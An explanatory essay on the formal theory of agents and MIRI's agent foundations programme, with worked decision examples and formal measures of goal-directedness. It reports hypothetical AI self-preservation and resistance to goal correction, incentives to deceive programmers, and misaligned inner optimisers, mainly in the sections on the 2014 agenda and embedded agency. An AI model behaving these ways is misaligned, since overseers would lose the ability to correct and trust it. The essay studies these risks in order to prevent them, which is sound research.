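# The formal theory of goal-directed agents: is it a field of its own?

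## What does it mean to call the study of agents a separate field?

The formal theory of agents is the attempt to state and prove general facts about systems that take in information and choose actions to bring about some outcome. People, animals, companies, chess programs and robots all fit that description more or less well. Most of the theory's tools come from probability, logic, economics and computer science. Researchers in its best-known branch, the agent foundations programme, are motivated mainly by AI safety.

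Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks, and building them is a large and successful branch of engineering. Some researchers hold that the study of agents is a separate field from that engineering. "Separate" can mean several things, and a person can consistently accept the claim in one sense and reject it in another. The differences are easiest to see in a small example, which also introduces most of the terms.

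### The parcel robot

A wheeled robot in a depot has a parcel to deliver to an office across the site. It can set off at once, or it can first recharge its battery at the depot and deliver late.

The robot is an agent, a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its only observation is the reading on the battery gauge. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the word broadly, for anything "that acts in an environment", including a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

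A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly conditional, chosen for its expected result, such as "charge, drive to the lift, ride up, unload". The early steps often make sense only because of the later ones, as with charging, which delivers nothing by itself. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each history of observations, so it also covers situations that may never come up. "Recharge if the gauge reads low, otherwise go" is a policy.

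The robot's goal is to get the parcel to the office. A goal in this sense only sorts outcomes into success and failure, which is too coarse for this choice because a late delivery is worse than a prompt one but much better than none. A utility function makes these distinctions by assigning a number to each outcome, such as 100 for a prompt delivery, 90 for a late one and 0 for no delivery. The numbers get their meaning from the agent's preferences between gambles. Under the method in *One-Off Decisions* (2023), a section of the same textbook's third edition, a utility of 90 for a late delivery means that the agent is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a lottery with a 90% chance of a prompt delivery and a 10% chance of none.

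Suppose the gauge reads high on half of the days and low on the other half. The direct trip succeeds 98% of the time after a high reading and 40% of the time after a low one. After a recharge, the trip succeeds 98% of the time whatever the earlier reading, but the parcel arrives late. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Setting off at once therefore has an expected value of 98 on a high day and 40 on a low day, and recharging first has an expected value of 0.98 × 90 = 88.2 on either. With two readings and two actions, there are four possible policies.

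| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Recharge only when the gauge reads low | 93.1 |
| Always recharge | 88.2 |
| Never recharge | 69.0 |
| Recharge only when the gauge reads high | 64.1 |

The policy at the top is optimal. If the gauge is taped over, the robot can no longer tell the days apart, and the best it can do is recharge every time, which yields 88.2. Seeing the gauge is therefore worth 4.9, the difference between the values of the two policies.

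That difference is an example of an incentive, a feature of a decision problem that makes it useful for an agent to observe, respond to or influence some variable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formally define a variable as having a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. The battery's charge has a response incentive because the only optimal policy recharges when the charge is low. The robot also has an incentive to influence the charge, since a fuller battery makes delivery more likely. Recharging is thus an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach a further goal. All of this follows from the table of probabilities and utilities, without any reference to the robot's circuitry.

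### What holds of every robot, and what training produces

If a robot has to move to deliver a parcel, and needs charge to move, then no sequence of actions that starts with an empty battery and no charger within reach will get the parcel to the office. This conclusion depends on the robot's body, since a solar panel on its roof would let it recharge, but not on whether hand-written rules, a neural network or a human with a remote control chooses its actions.

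Whether a given neural network will learn to recharge is a different sort of question, and the answer depends on how such networks are made. A neural network is in effect a very large formula. Numbers go in (the gauge reading, the robot's position), pass through layers of simple arithmetic, and come out as a score for each available action. Adjustable numbers in the formula, called weights, determine what the arithmetic does. Training usually starts from random weights, so the network's behaviour is useless at first. The designers let the network act, score the result, and have a program nudge the weights in whatever direction should raise that score. They repeat this, often millions of times. This method of learning by acting is called reinforcement learning, and the score for the result is called the reward.

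The designers choose the reward, the practice tasks and the nudging procedure. They do not write the finished behaviour, and for hard tasks nobody knows how to. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The parcel robot had four policies to compare, but in *Decision Processes*, Poole and Mackworth count about 10<sup>60</sup> for a toy robot that can make four moves on a grid of a hundred squares. The designers also cannot write a goal directly into a trained network, since a large one has billions of weights and none is labelled "deliver the parcel", so if the finished network has a goal, training put it there indirectly.

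An agent rewarded directly for what its designers want can perform worse than one rewarded for something else. Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, trained networks to decide when each of 40 robots should recharge in a simulated warehouse, built from the records of a real one that stores paper products. They wanted orders served quickly, and three of their training set-ups differed only in the reward. The policy rewarded directly for short service times took an average of 4,898 seconds per order in weeks of data that it had not trained on. Its performance improved early in training, then deteriorated after about 200,000 of the 4 million steps and never recovered. A reward for short queues gave 675 seconds, and a blend of the two rewards, with a bonus for keeping robots free while orders were waiting, gave 589. The best hand-written rule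 took 702 seconds under the same conditions.

An older experiment comes closer to the parcel robot. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) put a robot 55 millimetres across, driven by a tiny neural network, into a small arena with a charging area in one corner. They trained the network by artificial evolution, testing a population of different weight settings on the robot, breeding the best scorers with small random changes, and repeating the cycle for 240 generations. The score rewarded speed and distance from walls. The robot earned nothing for charging, and no points while it sat on the charger. But the simulated battery lasted only 50 steps of a possible 150, so a robot that never recharged could collect at most a third of the available points. This gave the robot an incentive to recharge, although nobody had written one into the score.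 The best robot of the last generation roamed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left.

Then they repeated the run with obstacles in the arena from the start, and the robot did not learn to reach the charger regularly. The battery still ran down, and recharging still gave the robot more time to score, so neither the fact about plans nor the incentive had changed. Training failed to produce a robot that acted on them, and finding this out took days of running real hardware.

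### Subject, method and use

The theory of agents could be separate from other fields in three ways. Its subject is separate if the facts about agents do not depend on the mechanism inside them. Its method is separate if people find those facts by proof rather than experiment. Its use is separate if people who build networks need the theory and their own field does not provide it. Alex Altair (2025) makes all three claims within a few paragraphs of *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*: the phenomenon is "substrate-independent", the methods are "almost exclusively mathematical", and the results will help people build safe optimisers.

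A field can be separate in its use, its method or its subject, and it can be separate in one of these ways without the others. Battery chemistry is separate from network engineering only in use. A robot builder needs it and will not learn it from training networks, but it concerns particular materials and chemists discover it in the laboratory. A theorem about how fast one type of network learns is established by proof, but its subject is a mechanism. The fact that a robot stops when its battery is flat holds for any controller, but engineers do not need a separate field to learn it.

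The claim that the study of agents has its own subject would gain support from a body of general statements whose premises mention only observations, actions and outcomes, and which hold for systems that otherwise have little in common. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, think such common ground exists. They treat agency as goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction, and they find it in bacteria, football teams, governments and trained policies. They consider adaptation its most important mark. In their example, Mr Jones runs a sprinkler because it makes his grass green, and he would probably run it less if his grass needed less water. An outside observer can test for adaptation by changing the consequences of an action and seeing whether the behaviour changes in response.

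However, a fact that is true of both a lamp and a corporation may be too uninformative to be worth knowing, and the flat-battery fact is close to that. The case for a separate subject needs results that are informative as well as general. They should let someone who knows only the decision problem predict something about an agent that they would otherwise have to discover by taking it apart.

It would count against the claim if the interesting facts about agents often depended on their machinery. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) raises this worry from the perspective of embodied cognition, the view that intelligence arises from the continuous interaction of body, perception and surroundings. If matter itself does part of the computing, a theory that abstracts from matter leaves out some of what it set out to explain. Floreano and Mondada's robot is a modest example. In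 an earlier corridor task, its best controllers settled at about three quarters of top speed, and the right speed depended on how the sensors responded and how often the network updated. A defender can answer that sensor response and update rate belong in the description of the decision problem, so the best speed is still a fact about the problem. That seems right, but if the description has to include most of the machine's details before the theory yields anything, the theory is barely independent of mechanism.

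**Method.** The table of four policies is an example of knowledge by proof. Given the probabilities and utilities, the optimal policy is worth 93.1, and no trial run could overturn that. Altair reports never having felt the need for an experiment in this work, and likens it to the theory of computation. Researchers support the claim of a separate method whenever they settle an open question about agents by getting the definitions right and deducing the rest.

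It loses support wherever the definitions or premises have to come from measurement. For example, we can learn only by counting that a robot with a low gauge completes 40% of its trips. An anonymous commenter on Altair's post raises the corresponding objection to the whole theory, pointing out that people and present-day AI models resemble ideal agents in some respects but not others, and that only observation can show which. Altair admits to being not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. In *About this wiki*, an introduction to the work of Altair's research group Dovetail, Altair adds that there are very few statements about the field that most researchers would accept without modification. This is awkward for a field that relies on proof, because a proof can settle a dispute only among people who accept its definitions. But young branches of mathematics have gone through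 the same stage, so the disagreement may be due to the field's youth. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), a friendly reply to Altair, treats the question of whether the work is mathematics, science or philosophy as unsettled.

The claim that a separate theory of agents is useful holds only if network builders need the theory and their professional training does not already supply it. In the warehouse study, Bischoff and colleagues say that one can mostly judge design choices like theirs only through "lengthy experimentation", which suggests a gap in what network builders know. It is less clear that a theory of agents would fill it. By definition, an optimal policy for service time would have beaten all the others on service time. Training the network did not produce one, and a theory of optimal policies does not explain that failure.

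People who build agents already have a good deal of agent theory. Bischoff and colleagues model their problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that link them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents the model as abstract enough to cover both the voltages in a robot arm and the decision to go to graduate school. Bischoff and colleagues also add a hand-coded rule that removes the option of not charging once a robot's battery is down to 20%.

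The better evidence for separateness in use would be a question that builders must answer before they run the system, because a failed trial would do too much harm, and that they can't answer from their textbooks or from tests on weaker systems. A stranded warehouse robot does little harm, since someone can walk over with a trolley. Altair thinks that powerful AI agents are "fatally dangerous by default", so nobody could responsibly build one just to see what it does. If that is right, builders need a theory of agents, provided it can answer the question. But if they can learn what they need from systems too weak to do much harm, correcting as they go, they could manage without the theory even if it were true, general and provable.

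## What did the agent foundations programme set out to study?

The agent foundations programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that was based in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

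The programme's founding document is a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They start from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using and to resist anyone who tried to change its goals. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they describe six topics they thought people could start working on immediately.

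### The 2014 agenda

Four of the six topics come under "highly reliable agent design", which aims for an agent that behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined.

An agent that pursues goals in the real world needs a realistic model of it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that observes an environment from outside, one bit at a time, and favours the simplest explanations of what it sees. A real agent is part of its environment, so the programme set out to study which explanations it should consider and how it should find the things it cares about within them. For example, if the agent's goal is to make diamond, which people define by an arrangement of atoms, its best model of the world may be a program in which nothing is labelled "atom".

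It also needs a decision theory, a rule for picking the best available action. A deterministic program will take only one action, so it is unclear how to define what would happen if it took another. This problem matters most when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, because the copy will make the same move even though neither can affect the other.

The third topic is logical uncertainty, or what a reasoner should believe when it hasn't had time to work out the consequences of what it knows. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But someone can know every part of a complicated machine and still not know which chute a ball dropped into it will come out of, because working it out takes too long.

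The remaining problem is how an agent can trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agent can't check all of the successor's choices in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. In formal logic, it also can't argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor's must be too because they reason the same way, since that style of argument leads to contradictions.

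The programme puts error tolerance under a separate heading, because even a highly reliable agent may have the wrong goal. Programmers may give it that goal by mistake, and by default the agent would have an incentive to stop them from correcting it. Soares and Fallenstein want a way of reasoning that makes an agent accept correction, a property they call corrigibility. Their toy problem is to find preferences that would make an agent switch off when someone presses a shutdown button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

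The last heading, value specification, concerns the goals themselves. A system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap test subjects, and nobody can list every unstated condition on "cure cancer", so the system has to learn what people value. But if its examples are scenes of happy people marked "good", it may conclude that cheerful animatronic dolls are just as good. The research problem is how the system can notice what its examples leave ambiguous and ask about it.

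Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics by four tests: people could make progress immediately, few others were already working on the problem, the results would help with aligned systems in particular, and the work could not safely be left to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people were already studying it. Computer vision fails the last test, since an AI that was good at engineering but had poor vision could still improve it. Corrigibility meets that test because a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers would be a bad source of advice on removing that incentive.

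Their topics pass the third test less clearly than the others. They report that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI research, and they concede that progress on them might make it easier to design intelligent systems of any kind. They answer that a poorly understood system might well become superintelligent, but that people probably could not align it.

The programme is based on the view that good behaviour in tests is not enough to justify confidence in a machine. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary search program was meant to produce an oscillator. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would never have found that solution in a simulation of the circuit, and a smarter system could find stranger ones. People therefore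 also need to know exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system solves it. They can study only the first question before such systems exist.

The programme's model for the first part is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No machine can search the whole tree, but the description defines what practical shortcuts should approximate.

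The comparison makes the agenda look somewhat better than it should. Shannon started from a game with known rules, while several of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems amount to working out what the rules are. If they found the rules, though, the answer would hold for any machine that plays the game, and a separate subject of agents would need results that general.

There was also a more practical reason for staying abstract. Nobody knew much about how superintelligent systems would work, as MIRI noted on its web page for the agenda, so it made sense to study what all of them would have in common. This reason is weaker now that neural networks are the obvious candidate and researchers can study them directly, although superintelligent systems may still turn out to have some unfamiliar design.

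### A second agenda and a new name

The agent foundations agenda was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on a second agenda, about machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) organised this second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, around the question of which design principles would best keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests as those systems became more intelligent and autonomous. That July MIRI renamed the older agenda to distinguish the two, according to a note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

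So the name "agent foundations" has marked a contrast with machine learning from the beginning. According to an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, MIRI cancelled the machine learning agenda when Taylor and LaVictoire left.

### Embedded agency

In 2018 two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, rearranged the 2014 problems around one central difficulty, that an agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of a text they first posted online, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary like the screen and controller, she is too small to hold a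 full model of the world, she can alter her own mind, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

Demski and Garrabrant think that the best current theories of rational choice describe Alexei. The parcel robot is the same kind of agent, with a single gauge and a complete table of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy equally well, and they sort the problems she faces into four overlapping groups. Most of the problems in these groups date from 2014.

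| Problem | Heading in the 2014 agenda | Heading in *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | Highly reliable agent design | Embedded world-models |
| Uncertainty about logical facts | Highly reliable agent design | Embedded world-models |
| Choosing an action | Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory |
| Trusting a smarter successor | Highly reliable agent design | Robust delegation |
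| Accepting correction | Error tolerance | Robust delegation |
| Learning what people value | Value specification | Robust delegation |
| Parts of an agent that pursue goals of their own | None | Subsystem alignment |

Subsystem alignment is the added problem. An agent whose goal is to save the world might create a helper whose only goal is to make money, and the helper might then propose profitable plans that would destroy the world. Such a mismatch can also arise by accident. A search through a large enough space of possible programs may find one that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, which need not match the goal of the original search. Demski and Garrabrant's example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. Of the problems in the table, this one is the most closely related to how engineers make neural networks, since training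 is also a search.

Demski and Garrabrant use a small model to show why tests may not establish that such a by-product is safe. Someone needs a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. To rule out all of them, an observer would have to wait until the slowest one would have printed its 0, and that wait grows faster with the length of the program than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of the same length doesn't help, because the longest wait is so extreme that it dominates the average. Engineers usually don't need a guarantee this strict, and the problem applies only to people who can't look inside the program. Research on the internal workings of networks, such as OpenAI's on sparse circuits, tries to let people look inside them.

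Demski and Garrabrant also gave a different reason for doing the work. Soares and Fallenstein had listed things that would be valuable to know for aligning AI. *Embedded Agency* is about "a central mystery about how the universe works", and Demski and Garrabrant liken their research to science and more applied alignment work to engineering. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is, but they don't expect future systems to cause accidents by being "bad at counterfactuals". This reason fits the idea of a separate subject better than the 2014 one did, but it makes the programme's usefulness harder to check, because no particular accident would show that the theory had been missing.

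### The 2017 project, and what the name covers

By the time *Embedded Agency* appeared, MIRI was putting most of its effort into a separate and largely secret line of research that it had begun in 2017. This research is easy to confuse with agent foundations. Soares described it as a search for practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure used to train modern neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", and was unsure whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Agent foundations had continued alongside it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) calls agent foundations a continuing priority and *Embedded Agency* MIRI's biggest publication of 2018.

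Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected readers who thought the 2020 announcement meant that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, and he distinguished two senses of the term. It can mean work in the spirit of the 2014 agenda, which focuses on highly reliable agent design and applies the same outlook to corrigibility and value learning. It can also mean work on the puzzles in *Embedded Agency*, which are mostly the same as the 2014 agenda's, with subsystem alignment added.

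Bensinger thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name, since "agent foundations" can suggest a plan to build an agent with open-ended goals, which was not the intention. Bensinger argued that the first AI systems with general intelligence should almost certainly not be "agentic" in every sense, but that their builders should understand the components of agency, such as planning, self-modelling and optimisation.

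Rice suspects that some people use "agent foundations" only for highly reliable agent design, because MIRI worked on that most. Others use it for any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency, which includes much work from outside the programme. For example, Everitt, Carey and colleagues, who defined response incentives, work with causal models rather than MIRI's logical ones. But Soares and Fallenstein had also considered incentives when they called for agents with no incentive to manipulate or deceive in the first place. They took the claim that more resources help with nearly any goal from a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, and researchers on power-seeking have since tried to prove when it holds.

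The programme's boundary seems to depend more on where researchers worked than on what they asked. Matt MacDermott of the Causal Incentives Working Group published summaries of agent foundations work in 2023. People with different tools arrived at similar questions, which is weak evidence that the questions are not peculiar to MIRI. It is weak because the groups read each other's work, and Demski and Garrabrant cite earlier work by Everitt.

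### After MIRI

In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A few months later its newsletter announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but rejected both options.

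Their decision counts against the programme's usefulness, especially because they had started it. But it has little bearing on whether agents have a theory of their own, because the founders did not say that the questions were badly posed or that someone else had answered them.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024), who had been out of a job for a little over a month, asked readers for donations and promised to continue the research. The main project was "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. Demski also hoped to work more openly, having found that secret research lacks feedback and is probably slower as a result.

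Several small groups now carry on the programme. One of them, Altair's Dovetail, trains newcomers. Altair advertised a first fellowship in September 2024 and another in August 2025, and fellows were giving talks in early 2026.

Iliad organises conferences on the mathematics of agency. Its *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes the third, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 2–6 March 2026, as a conference of about 35 people, which gives a sense of how small the field is. It lists six topics: decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality (the best that an agent can do with limited computing power). The previous year's announcement, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, also lists game theory and the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that different minds will settle on the same high-level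 concepts. The scope has grown since 2014, but the six topics for 2026 don't include corrigibility or value learning, the two topics most obviously about safety.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents using the mathematics of learning from data. Its best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. This framework is for a reasoner who, like Emmy, may not have the true hypothesis among those it considers. MIRI counted it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Kosoy published a long status report on the agenda in 2023 and three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026.

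The newest group, AIXI Labs, announced itself in July 2026. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It is named after AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff's predictor so that it also acts. The lab wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence threatens human survival. It also wants to develop safeguards for variants of AIXI, then apply them to systems built on language models. In the longer term, it hopes to reduce confusion about intelligence, corrigibility and alignment. It compares that aim to MIRI's historical research mission, but is more optimistic about publishing openly.

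AIXI is a surprising choice of model for a successor to MIRI, since Demski and Garrabrant had used it as their example of an Alexei, an agent that stands outside its world. AIXI Labs lists how to model embedded agents among its open questions. It believes that AI agents trained to pursue long-term rewards will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. A commenter on the announcement accepted that theorists could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to expect the same of the systems that companies train.

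Cole Wyeth, one of the founders, is moving from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" to more direct safety research. Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon, partly because an earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions.

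## When does a system count as pursuing a goal?

The groups doing this research all study agents, but they have no agreed test for telling agents from other things. Every system behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, so this can't distinguish agents. For any record of a system's behaviour, we can define a function that assigns a utility of 1 to behaving exactly that way and 0 to behaving in any other way, and the system will have maximised it. By this standard, a rock would count as pursuing a goal whether it lay still or rolled down a hill.

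An even simpler choice is a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, which makes every action optimal, including whatever the system did. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this point to early work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring goals from behaviour. It adds the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which an observer can describe as its goal.

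This triviality objection doesn't affect the parcel robot's table, because someone supplied the robot's utilities at the start. But it rules out defining an agent simply as a thing that maximises some utility function. A workable definition has to limit which utility functions count, or require more of the system than behaviour that fits one. A working thermostat is a good test case because people disagree about whether it has a goal even when they fully understand how it works.

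### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it. An observer who takes what he called the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what serves those desires. The observer could instead take the physical stance and calculate from the laws of physics, or the design stance and reason from how the system's makers designed it to work. Attributing a desire to reach the ground to a falling stone doesn't help, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and the supposed desire does not.

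Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

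Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many candidate goals or many candidate rules. In the most general version, every extra bit in a candidate's shortest description halves its weight. This solves the problem of the rock, because a utility function that lists the rock's every movement has a very long description, so it gets almost no weight.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because its rule as a device, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as short as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a much clearer agent, even without look-ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

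They tested the method on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to the last move and to whatever was in front of the triangle, while the candidate agents headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent description by over 900 to one. The odds also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

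Two other runs show how much the result depends on which descriptions are compared. In one, the triangle changed its destination partway. For the same behaviour, the device description scored higher than agents with a single fixed goal, but much lower once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. In the other run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Guessing uniformly among the four possible moves would have predicted its path slightly better than either description, but the formula has no option for "neither".

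The general version has a deeper problem, because its possible devices include a program that works out the best action for a goal and takes it. Describing an agent as a device therefore requires only that program, whose length does not grow with more observation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, which reduces the problem but makes the answer depend on what is hard to compute.

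### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method is based only on what a system does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so its success is an accident. They also note that when a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it much.

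Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition formalizes the idea behind Mr Jones and his sprinkler. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

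The experimenter now makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, and gives it time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. Two further experiments establish what the change was for:

- The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.
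- The experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its movement. If the mouse still changes its choices when the cheese moves, those changes are a mechanical reaction, because they no longer achieve anything.

Kenton and colleagues express these experiments in causal diagrams and prove that, under demanding assumptions, the experiments correctly identify every decision and goal. The agents must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to alter any relationship in the model and let the agents learn of the change. The procedure also fails when a person and a robot share one goal, because it merges them into a single agent.

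A finished thermostat is not an agent on this definition, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stops adapting once its weights are frozen.

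They regard this as an insight about where simple agents get their goal-directedness. The implications for language models are less clear. MacDermott and colleagues of the Causal Incentives Working Group point out that a language model can learn some things from its prompt. If told that a button now does the opposite of what it used to do, it may adapt without any change to its weights.

### A score for goal-directedness

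*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by some of the same researchers, returns to prediction but gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

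Clumsy agents have goals too, so the prediction can't assume perfect play. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice, these policies have the form

π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) = exp(β · U(a, s)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(β · U(b, s))

Here s is what the system observes, U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. A system with n options and an actual policy π then scores

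MEG(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[log π<sub>β</sub>(a | s)] + log n

The first term is the accuracy of the best goal-based prediction. A random guess has accuracy −log n, so adding log n subtracts that baseline. With several decisions, the score is the sum of these differences.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because consistent failure isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a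 minus sign could mark such cases.

They answer the triviality objection by requiring the observer to name the outcomes that the utility function may depend on, excluding the system's own actions. If actions were allowed, every deterministic policy could get the top score. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would be uninformative. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

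In a small experiment on a grid with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square long, but only 17 to 21 when it was longer. More policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was to reach only those squares.

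### Four controllers and two definitions

The adaptation test and MEG give different answers for some very simple machines. One example is a controller that reads a thermometer and switches a heater on or off in a room that is too cold half of the time and too warm the other half. The room becomes comfortable if the heater is on when the room is too cold or off when it is too warm, and stays uncomfortable otherwise. The utility function is comfort.

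| Controller | MEG | Agent by the adaptation test? |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | No |
| Thermostat jammed on | 0 | No |
| Controller that reverses its rule if the heater turns out to cool | 0.69 | Yes |
| The same controller, but choosing wrongly a fifth of the time | 0.19 | Yes |

The thermostat has the highest possible MEG score, but it is not an agent by the adaptation test. The clumsy controller in the bottom row is an agent by that test, though its MEG score is much lower. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat cools the room whenever it is already cold, and its score is still 0.69 because it always makes the room uncomfortable.

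MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured, and they suggest computing it across changed conditions as well, which works in this example. Suppose the machine heats on half of the days and cools on the other half, and the score covers both. The thermostat can't detect which kind of day it is, so it gets the room to the right temperature half of the time. Every other policy without that information does the same, so the thermostat's score drops to 0. If the self-correcting controller can detect whether the machine heats or cools that day, its score stays at 0.69.

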